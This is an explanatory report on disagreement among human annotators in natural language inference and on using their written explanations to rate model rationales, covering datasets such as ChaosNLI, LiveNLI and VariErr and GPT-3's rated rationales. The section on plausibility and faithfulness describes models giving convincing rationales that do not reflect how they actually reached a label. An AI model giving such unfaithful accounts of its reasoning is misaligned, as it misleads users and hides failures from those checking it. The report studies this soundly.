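# Using human explanations to evaluate and improve model rationales in natural language inference

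## Inference items, disagreement and written reasons

In natural language inference (NLI), a person or language model takes one sentence (the premise) as true and judges a second (the hypothesis). The label is entailment if the hypothesis must be true, contradiction if it must be false, and neutral if it could be either. Researchers also call the task recognising textual entailment. For years they used it as a general test of language understanding, reasoning that a system that cannot tell what follows from a sentence has hardly understood it.

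Many items are easy. For example, in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) gave annotators the premise "Two dogs are running through a field." The hypothesis "There are animals outdoors" is an entailment. "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" is neutral, because the dogs may be old and may not be chasing a stick. "The pets are sitting on a couch" is a contradiction, because a dog cannot run and sit at the same time.

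Annotators disagree on other items. In *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanations*, Jiang, Tan and de Marneffe (2023) used the premise "i get sick of winter just looking everything so dead i hate that" with the hypothesis "I'm so sick of summer." Contradiction received 65% of the votes, neutral 35% and entailment none. The annotators also explained their choices in writing. One chose contradiction because the speaker is sick of winter, not summer. Another chose contradiction after inferring that a person who hates dead foliage probably loves the season when everything is alive. A third chose neutral because the same person might complain about the summer heat too.

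These annotators all read the sentences correctly, but they differ over whether the two sentences concern the same season and how far a reader may guess beyond what is written. Label variation occurs when people give one item different labels for valid reasons. The labels' shares (here 0, 35 and 65%) form the item's label distribution. The label distribution does not show within-label variation, such as the different reasoning that led two annotators to choose contradiction.

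The definition of the task allows for disagreement. In formal logic, a premise entails a hypothesis if the hypothesis is true in every possible world where the premise is true. NLI researchers have mostly used a looser definition from 2006, under which a premise entails whatever a typical human reader would infer from it to be most likely true, given ordinary background knowledge. Some linguists wanted stricter rules about which knowledge counts. Others replied that the point was to model the inferences people make in practice, and the field largely adopted their view. But if human inference is the standard, there is no further authority to decide who is right when people infer different things.

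### Where the items come from

Two large English collections supply the items that later researchers relabelled and explained. The older is SNLI, the Stanford corpus of 570,152 sentence pairs, which Bowman and colleagues built with about 2,500 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each worker saw a photo's caption but not the photo, and wrote one new caption that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. A pair's first label is therefore the one its writer intended. Four more workers labelled about a tenth of the pairs, and any label with at least three of the five votes became the "gold" label. All five labels matched on 58% of these pairs, and no label reached three votes on 2%.

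Tying both sentences to one photo removes most of the difficulty of deciding whether they describe the same event. The premise "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" and the hypothesis "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean" contradict each other if they report the same sinking, and are neutral if they report two. Bowman and colleagues point out that neither assumption works as a general rule. Assuming that two sentences never describe the same event leaves almost no contradictions, while assuming that they always do makes a sentence about a Supreme Court appointment contradict one about having a sandwich for lunch.

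Captions are a narrow kind of English, however, and rarely mention time, belief or possibility. In *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) therefore applied nearly the same method to ten genres, including telephone conversations, travel guides, government reports and fiction. Their corpus, MNLI, has 433,000 pairs, and its premises average 22 words, compared with 14 in SNLI. The winter and summer item comes from MNLI, where no photo establishes what the two sentences are about. Even so, the rate of unanimous agreement was 58.2%, almost the same as in SNLI.

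In both collections, about two in five validated pairs had at least one dissenting annotator. Researchers usually kept the majority label and ignored the others.

### Disagreement that more votes do not remove

That practice makes sense if disagreement is noise, caused by lapses of attention around a right answer, because more votes would then cancel it out. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, tested this by asking 50 people per pair to set a slider between "definitely not true" and "definitely true". The ratings clustered around one point on most of the 496 pairs they kept, but about 20% had a substantial second cluster. Models that allowed several clusters generally predicted held-out ratings at least as well as models that assumed one. In a smaller exploratory study, disagreement rose when raters saw a whole paragraph of context, although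 longer texts also make the task harder.

*What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* (Nie, Zhou and Bansal, 2020) introduced ChaosNLI, a dataset with 100 new annotations for each of 3,113 SNLI and MNLI items on which only three of the original five annotators had agreed. The new annotators chose from the same three labels. Their majority label differed from the original one on 25% of the SNLI items and 32% of the MNLI items.

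Some of those changes only show that five votes are too few. One premise describes a woman sitting on a bench wearing headphones, and the hypothesis is that she is listening to music. The original vote was three to two for entailment, but 93 of the 100 new annotators chose neutral, so the item is barely ambiguous. Another premise describes a person gliding at sunrise with a huge parachute, and the hypothesis is that the person "is falling to safety with the parachute". The hundred votes split evenly between entailment and neutral, and there is little reason to expect another hundred votes to settle it.

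Carelessness is a poor explanation for the even splits, because Nie and colleagues mixed in test items with near-unanimous answers and blocked any worker whose accuracy on them fell below 75%. They deliberately picked low-agreement items, however, so their sample overstates how common the problem is. The changed majorities amount to roughly 4% of the full SNLI development set and 5% of the MNLI set, each of which has about 10,000 items.

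The annotators on split items also don't seem to be guessing. For *In the Eye of the Beholder*, Riedler, Orth and colleagues (2026) had five people relabel each of 225 SNLI items and rate their own confidence from 1 to 6. Confidence averaged 5.39 on unanimous items and 4.67 on items that split three to two, which is lower but still well above the midpoint of the scale. Jiang and colleagues let annotators tick several labels if they felt uncertain, but annotators ticked just one in 83% of responses. Most of the variation is between people who have each made up their minds. Confident people can still be wrong, though, and some disagreement is error, which the VariErr dataset is designed to separate from valid disagreement.

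Choi (2026), in *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?*, automatically tagged words such as "not", "every" and "few" in ChaosNLI and found that they account for only a few percent of the differences in disagreement between items. These words change which inferences a sentence supports, and readers might lose track of them. The figure might differ on ordinary NLI data, because ChaosNLI leaves out most high-agreement items. A hundred votes show how much people disagree, but grammar of this sort explains little of why, so the obvious remedy is to ask them for their reasons.

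### Highlights and explanations

*Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021) reviews 65 datasets of human reasons for labels and illustrates the two main forms, highlights and free text, with a single item. In the premise, a white race dog is running on a track. In the hypothesis, it is running around "his yard", and the label is contradiction. A highlight marks words in the two sentences, such as "track" and "yard". The free-text reason is "A race track is not usually in someone's yard", which connects the marked words with a fact that appears in neither sentence. This matters for inference because the step from premise to label often depends on something unstated.

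Researchers often use "explanation" and "rationale" to mean the same thing. This report uses "explanation" for a person's written reason for a label and "rationale" for a model's, to make the comparisons easier to follow.

*e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018), the largest set of explanations for NLI, adds explanations to the whole of SNLI. Annotators saw the premise, hypothesis and label, highlighted the words they thought essential to the label, then wrote an explanation that reused at least half of those words. One contradiction pairs an adult who "holds a stick" with an adult who walks away "empty-handed", and the annotator wrote that holding a stick implies using one's hands. The dataset has one explanation for each training pair and three for each validation and test pair.

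Many workers used templates of the form "just because [premise] doesn't mean [hypothesis]". Camburu and colleagues detected and replaced these explanations, which made up 11% of the total. The final error rate in a hand-graded sample of 1,000 was 9.62%. The rate was about twice as high for entailment, where the hypothesis often repeats part of the premise, so the annotator has little to add.

A more basic limit is that annotators had to explain a label that was already fixed. Someone who would have called a pair neutral still had to argue for contradiction if that was the given label. The three explanations of a test pair can give different reasons, but they all defend the same label, so they can't show whether anyone disagreed with it. In LiveNLI and VariErr, two later and much smaller datasets, annotators explained labels they had chosen themselves.

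### Plausibility and faithfulness

A reason written by a model can be judged on both plausibility and faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define plausibility as how convincing a reason is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the process behind the model's decision.

An SNLI item shows how a rationale can be plausible but unfaithful. The premise is that a man inspects a uniform, the hypothesis is that the man is sleeping, and the label is contradiction. Suppose a model gives that label with the rationale "A man who is inspecting something is awake." The rationale is plausible, since most readers would accept it. But the word "sleeping" occurs mostly in contradictions in SNLI, because workers often used it to write false captions. Camburu and colleagues cite earlier work in which a model given only the hypotheses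 predicted 67% of the labels correctly. If the model here predicted contradiction because of the word "sleeping", its rationale is unfaithful.

People cannot tell whether a rationale is faithful to the model by reading it. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgment of a rationale measures only plausibility, because anyone who understood the model well enough to check the rationale against it would not need the rationale. Comparing a rationale with human explanations also measures only plausibility, since those explanations record how people reached the label. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, warns that readable, persuasive but unfaithful reasons can give users unjustified confidence in a model's output and hide the ways it fails. Testing faithfulness requires methods that probe the model itself.

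### What a model can do with explanations

There are two common ways to give a model human examples. In few-shot prompting, the user puts a few worked examples into the prompt and leaves the model unchanged. In fine-tuning, a developer trains the model further on many examples, which changes its weights.

When models only had to give labels, a few examples once made a large difference. In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) tested six models trained only to predict text. Most did poorly on NLI without examples, did clearly better with one, and improved little after about ten. Newer models need less help. In the tests by Riedler and colleagues, a model with only four billion parameters matched the human majority on 91% of the text items without examples, although the majority label for most of those items was neutral.

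The remaining errors are hard to interpret. Madaan and colleagues examined 40 MNLI items marked as errors for Llama 3.1 405B, the largest model they tested, and judged all of them to be open to interpretation to some degree. On one item, 31 of ChaosNLI's 100 annotators had given the model's "wrong" answer. On such items, a label score is weak evidence of whether the model has understood the sentences, and its reason for the label may be better evidence.

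Rationales are harder to evaluate than labels, as the first experiments on e-SNLI showed. Camburu and colleagues trained a network to predict a label and then write a rationale for it. Learning from explanations did not improve its label accuracy, which was 83.96%, against 84.01% for the same network without rationales. The researchers then compared the rationales with human explanations using BLEU, which measures overlap in words and phrases. The network scored 22.40, and a human explanation compared with two others for the same item scored 22.51. By this measure, the rationales were about as similar to human explanations as human explanations were to each other, but when the researchers read the rationales for 80 correctly labelled items, they found only 35% of them correct.

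A second network wrote the rationale first and chose the label from it. This raised the share of correct rationales to 64% but lowered label accuracy to 81.71%. Its BLEU score of 27.58 was higher than the human one, even though about a third of its rationales were wrong. These networks were small and wrote far worse than current models do, but in their results a gain in label accuracy, resemblance to human explanations or rationale quality did not guarantee a gain in the others.

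All of this work used items with one fixed label. Two questions remain open for ambiguous items, where several labels have good explanations. The first is whether human explanations of these items can be used to evaluate a model's rationales when no single explanation is the right one. The second is whether a model writes better rationales when given those explanations in its prompt or training data.

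## Collecting explanations from people who disagree

One way to find out why annotators disagree about an item is to study its two sentences and guess. Jiang and de Marneffe (2022), in *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference*, did this for 450 items from ChaosNLI and 60 MNLI items on which no label had a majority. They arrived at ten sources of disagreement and grouped them into three classes, according to whether the source lies in the sentences, in gaps in the task's instructions or in annotators' habits.

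| Class | Category | What readers differ over |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence meaning | Lexical | How far a word stretches, such as whether 40,000 people in a stadium is "many" |
| | Implicature | Whether to count what a sentence only suggests, such as "not all" from "some" |
| | Presupposition | Whether to count what a sentence takes for granted ("What changed?" assumes that something did) |
| | Probabilistic enrichment | Whether to accept an inference that is likely but not certain |
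| | Imperfection | What a fragment or a sentence with typing errors means |
| Guidelines | Coreference | Whether both sentences concern the same person, thing or event |
| | Temporal reference | The time at which the hypothesis has to be true |
| | Interrogative hypothesis | How a question can be true or false |
| Annotator behaviour | Accommodating minimally added content | Whether to overlook a small addition, such as "said the report" |
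| | High overlap | Whether to accept a hypothesis that repeats the premise's words but doesn't strictly follow |

Probabilistic enrichment and lexical uncertainty were the most common causes of disagreement. Distinguishing the causes matters because different ones can produce similar label distributions. In one item, someone calls a thing absurd and Sir James nods. The hypothesis is that Sir James thinks it absurd. Of 100 annotators, 63 chose entailment and 35 chose neutral. Perhaps most of them thought a nod probably means agreement, but differed over whether "probably" is enough for entailment.

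In another item, Nur Jahan's father served as Mughal prime minister according to the premise, and her husband did according to the hypothesis. The votes were 24 for entailment, 45 for neutral and 31 for contradiction. A reader can be quite certain of the answer after deciding whether the two sentences refer to the same term of office. The uncertainty is about how to read the sentences, unlike in the Sir James item, where it is about the world.

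Jiang and de Marneffe could only suppose that annotators reasoned in these ways. The two people who applied the taxonomy, both with graduate training in linguistics, agreed fairly well, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.69, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. But they could have agreed about an annotator's reasons and both been wrong. Jiang and de Marneffe proposed free-text explanations as more direct evidence, and the next dataset includes them.

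### How LiveNLI works

LiveNLI is the source of the winter and summer item. Jiang, Tan and de Marneffe (2023), in *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI*, the published version of that work, describe how they chose its 122 items from the MNLI development set:

- 60 items on which no more than two of the original five annotators had agreed, which researchers normally throw out because they have no majority label;
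- 50 items from ChaosNLI, on which three of the five had agreed;
- 12 items on which all five had agreed, four for each label.

The linguists had already analysed both the 60 items and the 50 items, so the researchers could compare the annotators' reasons with the linguists' guesses.

The annotators were 48 native English speakers, recruited through the annotation company Surge AI and paid $0.60 an item. Each read the premise and the hypothesis (shown on screen as the "context" and the "statement") and marked the hypothesis as most likely true, most likely false, or possibly either. Those who felt uncertain could choose more than one label. All annotators then wrote an explanation of at least ten words for each label they chose and highlighted the words that mattered most to the explanation.

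The instructions were designed to prevent the uninformative explanations that had been a problem in earlier datasets. Annotators had to add new information and refer to specific parts of the sentences rather than repeat them. They were told to avoid "Just because X doesn't mean Y", a familiar template from e-SNLI, and to explain when X would not mean Y. Annotators who found the statement ambiguous had to give its possible meanings. Every item received at least ten responses, and the dataset has 1,415 explanations.

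To turn the responses into a label distribution, Jiang and colleagues gave each annotator one vote, divided it equally among the labels that the annotator had ticked, and averaged the votes. One premise describes people who encourage the view that a few invisible planes can fix anything, and the hypothesis is that a few such planes "are all it takes to fix certain issues". The published distribution is 50% entailment, 35% neutral and 15% contradiction. Ten responses would produce these figures if five people ticked only entailment, three only neutral, one only contradiction, and one both neutral and contradiction:

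- entailment: 5 / 10 = 0.50
- neutral: (3 + ½) / 10 = 0.35
- contradiction: (1 + ½) / 10 = 0.15

One real annotator ticked both neutral and contradiction on this item, reasoning that encouraging a view does not make it true or false.

Averaging the responses loses some information. If five people tick only entailment and five tick only neutral, the distribution is 50% entailment and 50% neutral. The distribution is the same if all ten tick both, though they then share a doubt rather than disagree. The separate responses and their explanations show which case occurred, but the distribution alone does not.

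The researchers included the 12 unanimous items to check attention, and planned to drop any annotator who missed the original label. The most popular label in LiveNLI matched the original on all 12, but many annotators chose another label and defended it sensibly, so the researchers abandoned the filter. For instance, one premise says that a museum displays the original wax models of some river gods, and the hypothesis is that thousands of people come to see them. All five MNLI annotators had chosen neutral. In LiveNLI, neutral received 73% and entailment 23%, and one annotator explained that museums generally draw many visitors, so thousands probably do come. Twelve items are too few to estimate how often five people agree on one label when another is also reasonable, but they show that it happens.

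### Why the person who chose the label should explain it

Jiang and colleagues call an explanation ecologically valid if the same person provides both the label and the explanation. The e-SNLI explanations don't meet this condition because they were written for labels that were already fixed. If the explanations of the wax models had been collected that way, every writer would have argued for neutral, and nobody would have made the remark about museums.

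The condition also guards against bias. Jiang and colleagues cite earlier work in which people were biased against explanations of labels they disagreed with. People may also struggle to write good explanations for labels that seem wrong to them.

Still, ecological validity concerns who wrote the explanation and doesn't guarantee that it is good or complete. Tan (2021), in *On the Diversity and Limits of Human Explanations*, points out that explaining a judgment often takes a deeper understanding than making it, and doubts that people can give valid explanations in every task. An annotator might see at once that a hypothesis is false and come up with a reason only when required to give one. LiveNLI explanations are therefore the best available record of what annotators think their reasons are, which is a little different from a record of how they reached the label.

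### Readers who answer different questions

In the item that Jiang and colleagues analyse most fully, the premise is that most pundits side with George Stephanopoulos, who argues that only air strikes would be politically acceptable. The hypothesis is that he "has a very large pundit following due to his stance on air strikes". The labels were 40% entailment, 30% neutral and 30% contradiction.

The hypothesis makes two claims, that the following is very large and that his stance is the cause of it. Annotators differed over which claim they were supposed to judge. Two of them concentrated on size:

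- One chose entailment because "most pundits" could well amount to a very large following.
- One chose neutral because a majority need not be a large number. He might have two followers out of three pundits. This annotator added that the pundits might also follow him for other reasons.

Two others accepted that he has a following and concentrated on the cause:

- One chose neutral because the pundits might follow him for some other reason.
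- One chose contradiction because nobody gains a large following overnight from a single event, so it must have come from something earlier.

Linguists call the question that a sentence is meant to answer its "question under discussion." The first pair of annotators took that question to be whether Stephanopoulos has a very large following, and the second pair took it to be whether pundits follow him because of air strikes. They saw the hypothesis without the conversation that would normally make its point obvious, so each annotator had to supply a context, and the pairs differed without either misreading anything.

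Anyone working with labels alone would count the two neutral votes as agreement, although one annotator doubted that the following was large and the other took it for granted. But the annotators who chose entailment and contradiction agreed that it was large. On this item, a shared label is a poor guide to whether two annotators understood the sentences in the same way.

Different questions under discussion turned up in 28 of the 122 items, making this the third most frequent source of variation after probabilistic enrichment and lexical uncertainty. Jiang and de Marneffe had already noticed the effect. In one of their items, the premise is that magnet schools "unfortunately" began to undo desegregation in Charlotte, and the hypothesis is that this happened "thanks to" the schools. Readers who think the point is what the schools did will choose entailment, as 81 of 100 annotators did, while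 those who think the point is whether this was a bad thing may choose contradiction, as 13 did. The original taxonomy had no category for such cases. LiveNLI added one, which replaced the two categories that the linguists had filed under annotator behaviour. Someone who accepts a hypothesis with an extra "said the report" may have considered the report beside the point rather than been careless.

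To compare the linguists' guesses with the annotators' reasons, one of the LiveNLI researchers read the explanations for each item and assigned taxonomy categories to them. The same kinds of reasons came up overall, but agreement with the earlier analysis on individual items was only 0.30, far below the 0.69 between the two linguists. The explanations also yielded slightly more categories per item (1.33 against 1.22). Some of the gap in agreement probably comes from the change of categories, and only one person did the new coding. Still, the linguists were better at listing the reasons people have than at identifying which reason applied to a given item. An expert's analysis of an ambiguous item is therefore a weak substitute for asking the people who labelled it.

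### One label, several reasons

Jiang and colleagues found 16 cases of within-label variation, about 13% of the items. They counted two explanations as different if the explanations focused on different parts of the sentences or relied on different assumptions. The winter and summer item is one of the 16 because one annotator chose contradiction assuming that both sentences concern the same season, and another chose it without that assumption.

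The 13% figure depends on how different two explanations must be to count as variation. In *Agree, Disagree, Explain*, Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025) sorted the LiveNLI explanations into eight kinds of reasoning, using the classification from *LiTEx* (2025). They then looked at four annotators who had 115 items in common. On the items where all four chose the same label, 62% of the pairs of explanations used the same kind of reasoning, so within-label variation is common by this measure. This doesn't conflict with the 13% figure, because annotators can reason differently from the same reading of the sentences.

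Annotators also differ in the kinds of explanation they tend to write. One of the four annotators relied on inferences from background knowledge in 54% of explanations, while two others did so in 20% and 16%. LiveNLI's annotators each covered between 1 and all 122 items, so the mix of habits varies from item to item. The explanations for an item are a sample of what people might say about it, and ten other people could have given different ones.

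One person's reason for a label can also change. Riedler and colleagues had annotators judge and explain each hypothesis twice, first against a photo's caption and later against the photo. They compared 850 pairs of explanations from items where the pattern of disagreement had shifted. In 234 pairs, the annotator kept both the label and roughly the same reason. In 157, the annotator kept the label but gave a new reason, a change that a dataset of labels would not have recorded. Such changes are unsurprising, since the photo could give annotators new evidence.

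### Why highlights are not enough

Highlights are cheaper to collect than free-text explanations and easier to compare, since a program can count the words that two people both marked. If highlights carried the same information, there would be little need for explanations. Jiang and colleagues were able to check whether they do because LiveNLI has both for every response.

Annotators rarely highlighted the same words. Krippendorff's alpha for the highlights averaged 0.22 across items, and rose only to between 0.25 and 0.31 among annotators who had chosen the same label or labels. In one item, the premise was about wrecks causing "fan excitement" and the hypothesis said much the same thing. Every annotator chose entailment, but alpha for their highlights was 0.08.

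Part of this disagreement is noise. The tool let annotators highlight whole clauses by dragging the cursor, and on average their explanations mentioned only 57% of the highlighted words. Jiang and colleagues cite an earlier study in which agreement rose when annotators had to click each word separately. A better tool would probably have raised agreement above 0.22.

On another item, three annotators disagreed in a way that no tool would fix. The premise describes a "brilliantly innocuous metaphor" devised by a master manipulator, and the hypothesis is that the manipulator created "the simile". All three annotators highlighted only the words "metaphor" and "simile", but each chose a different label. One chose entailment, believing that every metaphor is a kind of simile. Another chose neutral because the two are different but the manipulator could have created a simile too. The third chose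 contradiction because a simile is another type of speech. They disagreed about how the two words are related, which highlights can't show.

For e-SNLI, Camburu and colleagues required annotators to highlight words in both sentences for a contradiction, but allowed highlights only in the hypothesis for a neutral pair. An annotator who chose neutral therefore could not have marked a premise word such as "metaphor". If another annotator chose contradiction and marked that word, the rule would make their highlights differ even if both had relied on it.

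*LiTEx* also reports that people mark the same words for different reasons. This is a problem for the several NLI datasets that use highlights as explanations, because a model may pick out the same words as readers without capturing any of their reasons for marking them.

### LiveNLI as a yardstick

LiveNLI has clear advantages over e-SNLI for comparing a model's rationales with human explanations. Its explanations are more than twice as long, averaging 28.7 tokens (words or pieces of words) against 13.3. They also use a wider range of words. Jiang and colleagues measured this with entropy, which is low when a set of explanations repeats the same few words and high when it uses many different ones. LiveNLI scored higher even when they compared equal numbers of explanations per item. These differences may not be due entirely to the annotators, because LiveNLI's MNLI sentences are longer and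 more varied than e-SNLI's photo captions, and its instructions discouraged repetition.

In both datasets, explanations used the most varied vocabulary for neutral and the least varied for entailment. Someone explaining entailment can mostly reuse words from the two sentences, while someone explaining neutral or contradiction has to add something the premise leaves out. A rationale and an explanation will therefore tend to share more words when the label is entailment, however good or bad the rationale is.

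The range of words grew with each added explanation but levelled off after about five for a given label. Jiang and colleagues suggest that five might be a good compromise between variety and cost. However, when an item's ten responses split evenly among three labels, each label has only three or four explanations, so even LiveNLI often falls short of five where people disagree most. The measure also counts words rather than reasons, so a sixth annotator could introduce a new reading of the sentences in ordinary vocabulary and barely increase the measured range.

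Of more than 1,200 responses, the researchers found only six, on three items, whose explanations showed that the annotator had misread the sentences. All six had labels that differed from everyone else's on the item, and without the explanations these labels would have looked like honest disagreement. But this check catches only misreadings that are evident from the explanation, and a single LiveNLI response doesn't record whether anyone else finds its reasoning acceptable.

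The dataset is also small and narrow. Its makers kept it small because they meant it for testing models given a few examples in a prompt, including GPT-3, whose rationales they rated. They chose 110 of the 122 items because people had disagreed about them, so the shares of items with within-label variation or competing questions under discussion don't represent NLI in general. All the items come from MNLI, including any quirks its writers introduced, and all are in English. Other languages may leave different things unsaid and give readers other reasons to disagree.

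### VariErr's first round

The other main source of explanations is VariErr, which Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues built in two rounds (*VARIERR NLI*, 2024). In the first, four annotators labelled the same 500 items, randomly sampled from the MNLI part of ChaosNLI. Three were master's students in computational linguistics and the fourth was the paper's first author. They could give an item more than one label, and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each. If no label seemed suitable, they could answer "I don't know", which they did 331 times. The work took each annotator about 26 hours and produced 1,933 label-explanation pairs, about half of them for neutral. Agreement on the labels was 0.35. In the second round, the same four annotators judged whether each explanation made sense for its label.

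VariErr has about four times as many items as LiveNLI but a third as many explanations per item, and no label can have more than four explanations. Because the same people explained everything, a researcher can follow one annotator's reasoning across 500 items. *Fine-Grained Perspectives* (2026) does this, using the training, development and test sets created by the organisers of a 2025 shared task on learning from disagreement. Choi used VariErr to test whether words such as "not" and "most" in a hypothesis change the kinds of reasons people give, and detected no difference.

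Only 15 items appear in both VariErr and LiveNLI. Hong and colleagues examine one of them, about an author who starts with "a set of hunches" about what can go wrong in the management of an agency. The hypothesis is that the hunches "weren't realistic". Three of VariErr's four annotators chose neutral, all because the text doesn't show whether the hunches were realistic. Of the four LiveNLI annotators whom Hong and colleagues followed, three chose contradiction. Two of those three argued that an author who knows the subject, or who offers evidence, is unlikely to have unrealistic hunches.

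The third wrote, "It was not stated that the hunches were unrealistic." The same observation led the VariErr annotators to choose neutral, and on its face it supports neutral better than contradiction. The explanation is ecologically valid, since its writer did choose the label, but a rationale that closely resembled it would have the same mismatch between reason and label.

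## Rating rationales one at a time

A rationale can resemble a human explanation and share its faults, so a more direct test is to have someone read and judge it. But a single verdict of "good" or "bad" isn't very informative, because a bad rationale may misstate the premise, or it may describe the premise correctly but support a different label from the one it is meant to defend.

Jiang and colleagues therefore asked four yes-or-no questions about each rationale that GPT-3 wrote for LiveNLI and ChaosNLI items:

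- Plausible: could someone reading the two sentences understand them this way? If the rationale only describes what the sentences state, is the description accurate?
- Supports the label: does the label reasonably follow from what the rationale says about the sentences?
- Specific: does the rationale explain the label in detail, or does it mostly restate the sentences?
- Adds information: does it introduce any new facts about the subject?

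A rationale is valid if it is plausible and supports its label. The other two questions measure how informative it is.

When judging support, the rater has to assume that the rationale describes the sentences correctly, even if it doesn't. This keeps one mistake from counting twice. In one item, the premise is about parents who leave their children at a day care and miss out on bonding with them, and the hypothesis is that the day care is perfect for the children. GPT-3's rationale for the neutral label was that the speaker is talking in general and says only that someone will look after the children. The rationale failed on plausibility, presumably because it ignores the remark about bonding. It passed on support because neutral would be the right label if the speaker had said nothing else.

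### Where the questions come from

Jiang and colleagues adapted their criteria from *Reframing Human-AI Collaboration for Generating Free-Text Explanations* (Wiegreffe, Hessel and colleagues, 2021), in which crowdworkers rated rationales that an earlier version of GPT-3 wrote for SNLI items and multiple-choice questions about everyday life. The crowdworkers first saw a rationale without its item and judged whether it was factual and grammatical. They then saw the item and its label, and judged whether the rationale gave new information, helped to justify the label, contained enough information and was acceptable overall.

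Earlier researchers had usually combined several of these questions into one rating of "informativeness", which Wiegreffe and colleagues thought too coarse for analysing errors. The question about new information is meant to catch rationales that are true but useless because they repeat the item with the answer filled in. Jiang and colleagues dropped grammar and replaced factual accuracy with plausibility. Plausibility suits ambiguous items better because the rater has to decide whether a reading is possible rather than whether it is the right one.

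These questions are harder to answer than they look. Wiegreffe and colleagues had three crowdworkers judge each of GPT-3's 250 SNLI rationales and measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which was 0.52 for overall acceptability but only 0.04 for whether the rationale supported the label and -0.01 for whether it added new information. Alpha can be misleadingly low when nearly every answer is the same, but here the answers were fairly evenly split between yes and no. The crowdworkers had passed qualifying tests, and the researchers had revised the questions several times to improve agreement.

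Raters agree more on the overall verdict, but it can't replace the separate questions. Across both tasks, with human explanations and model rationales combined, the verdict's correlation was 0.22 with support for the label, 0.31 with grammar, and only 0.05 with new information.

### A temple and a church

The four criteria are easiest to see in an item about the church of Saint-Etienne. The premise is that a temple to Jupiter stood on the site in Roman times and the first Christian church, Saint-Etienne, followed in the fourth century. The hypothesis is that Saint-Etienne "had a temple to Jupiter and performed rituals during Roman times". Half of ChaosNLI's annotators chose contradiction, and the rest split evenly between entailment and neutral.

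One of GPT-3's rationales for contradiction starts from the fact that the temple came before the church, whereas the hypothesis implies that the church had the temple and performed the rituals. Its conclusion is that this might or might not be true, but isn't stated in the premise. The rater found the rationale plausible but generic, with no new information, and judged that it did not support its label. A claim that might or might not be true calls for the neutral label. The rationale does contain the start of a better argument, since a temple that came before the church was probably never part of it, but that conclusion is missing from GPT-3's text.

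Another rationale, for the neutral label, met all four criteria. Its argument was that a church of the period might have performed rituals for Jupiter because Christianity was still a young religion, but that the premise leaves this unknown. The remark about Christianity adds new information and gives a reason for doubt beyond the lack of evidence in the premise. Some readers will find it far-fetched that a Christian church would honour Jupiter, but the plausibility question is lenient, and each rater has to decide how lenient to be.

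### The 2023 ratings

The model was text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3 that is now several generations old, so the results are mainly of historical interest. Its prompt contained 11 worked examples with human explanations from LiveNLI. For each new item, the model named the labels that people might choose and wrote a rationale for each. The rationales came before the labels in one version of the prompt (explain-then-predict) and after them in the other (predict-then-explain).

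One of the researchers rated the rationales for 35 randomly chosen items. The rationales were in shuffled order, and the rater could not see which prompt had produced them or how people had labelled the item. There were 68 rationales from explain-then-predict and 70 from predict-then-explain, with very similar results:

| | Explain-then-predict | Predict-then-explain |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | 75.0% | 77.1% |
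| Supports the label | 80.9% | 81.4% |
| Specific | 38.2% | 37.1% |
| Adds information | 10.3% | 5.7% |

The largest relative difference is in new information, but it amounts to seven rationales against four. Only about 60% of all the rationales were valid, meaning both plausible and supportive of their label. The low scores for informativeness are less worrying because, as Jiang and colleagues point out, some labels need little explanation and some sentences give a writer no reason to add outside facts.

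Contradiction rationales were the least likely to support their label. Jiang and colleagues give the rate as 67.8%, against 88.2% for the other labels, although the counts in their appendix come to about 70% and 89%. Combining those counts for the two prompts also shows a different problem with neutral:

| Label | Rationales | Plausible | Supports the label | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 33 | 82% | 91% | 76% |
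| Neutral | 48 | 67% | 88% | 58% |
| Contradiction | 57 | 81% | 70% | 56% |

As in the Saint-Etienne example, GPT-3's rationales for contradiction often read the sentences sensibly but showed only that the hypothesis was uncertain. Its rationales for neutral usually supported the right label, but they misdescribed the sentences or read them oddly more often than the contradiction rationales did. The two labels had almost the same share of valid rationales, so a single quality score would have hidden this difference.

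Agreement can't be measured with only one rater, and the published examples suggest that it might have been low. On the item about George Stephanopoulos and his pundit following, GPT-3's rationale for contradiction was that the size of the following is unknown. The rater called this implausible but accepted that it supported the label. But an unknown size is a reason to choose neutral, and the rater had decided that much the same reasoning did not support the label in the Saint-Etienne item. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that several raters would have given a better assessment.

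An earlier version of the paper has a rougher count that sounds much worse. Jiang and colleagues examined 218 explain-then-predict rationales for 70 items and found at least one bad rationale for 32 of the items. Of the 218 rationales, 29 were highly implausible and 7 described the sentences inaccurately, so at most 17% were bad. The share of items with a bad rationale is far higher because GPT-3 wrote about three rationales per item, and a single bad one was enough to count against the item.

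That prompt required a probability for every label, and GPT-3 nearly always wrote a rationale for all three, including labels that hardly anyone had chosen. On average, the labels with bad rationales had received only 10% of the human votes. On the "metaphor" and "simile" item, for example, GPT-3's rationale for contradiction wrongly stated that the premise leaves it uncertain who created the metaphor. In this count, the researchers looked only for implausible and inaccurate rationales and did not check whether each rationale supported its label. The two sets of results therefore can't show whether GPT-3 did better with the later prompts.

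### What the comparison leaves out

The experiment compared two orders of writing and found little difference between them. Both prompts contained human explanations, so the results don't show whether such explanations help a model write better rationales. The comparison would have looked the same if the explanations had improved every rationale or made every one worse.

Jiang and colleagues also used a third prompt, which contained no explanations. It asked only for labels, as a baseline for judging GPT-3's label predictions, so it produced no rationales to rate. To measure the effect of the explanations, they would have needed a prompt that asked for rationales without showing any human explanations, and a rater who judged those rationales blind alongside the others.

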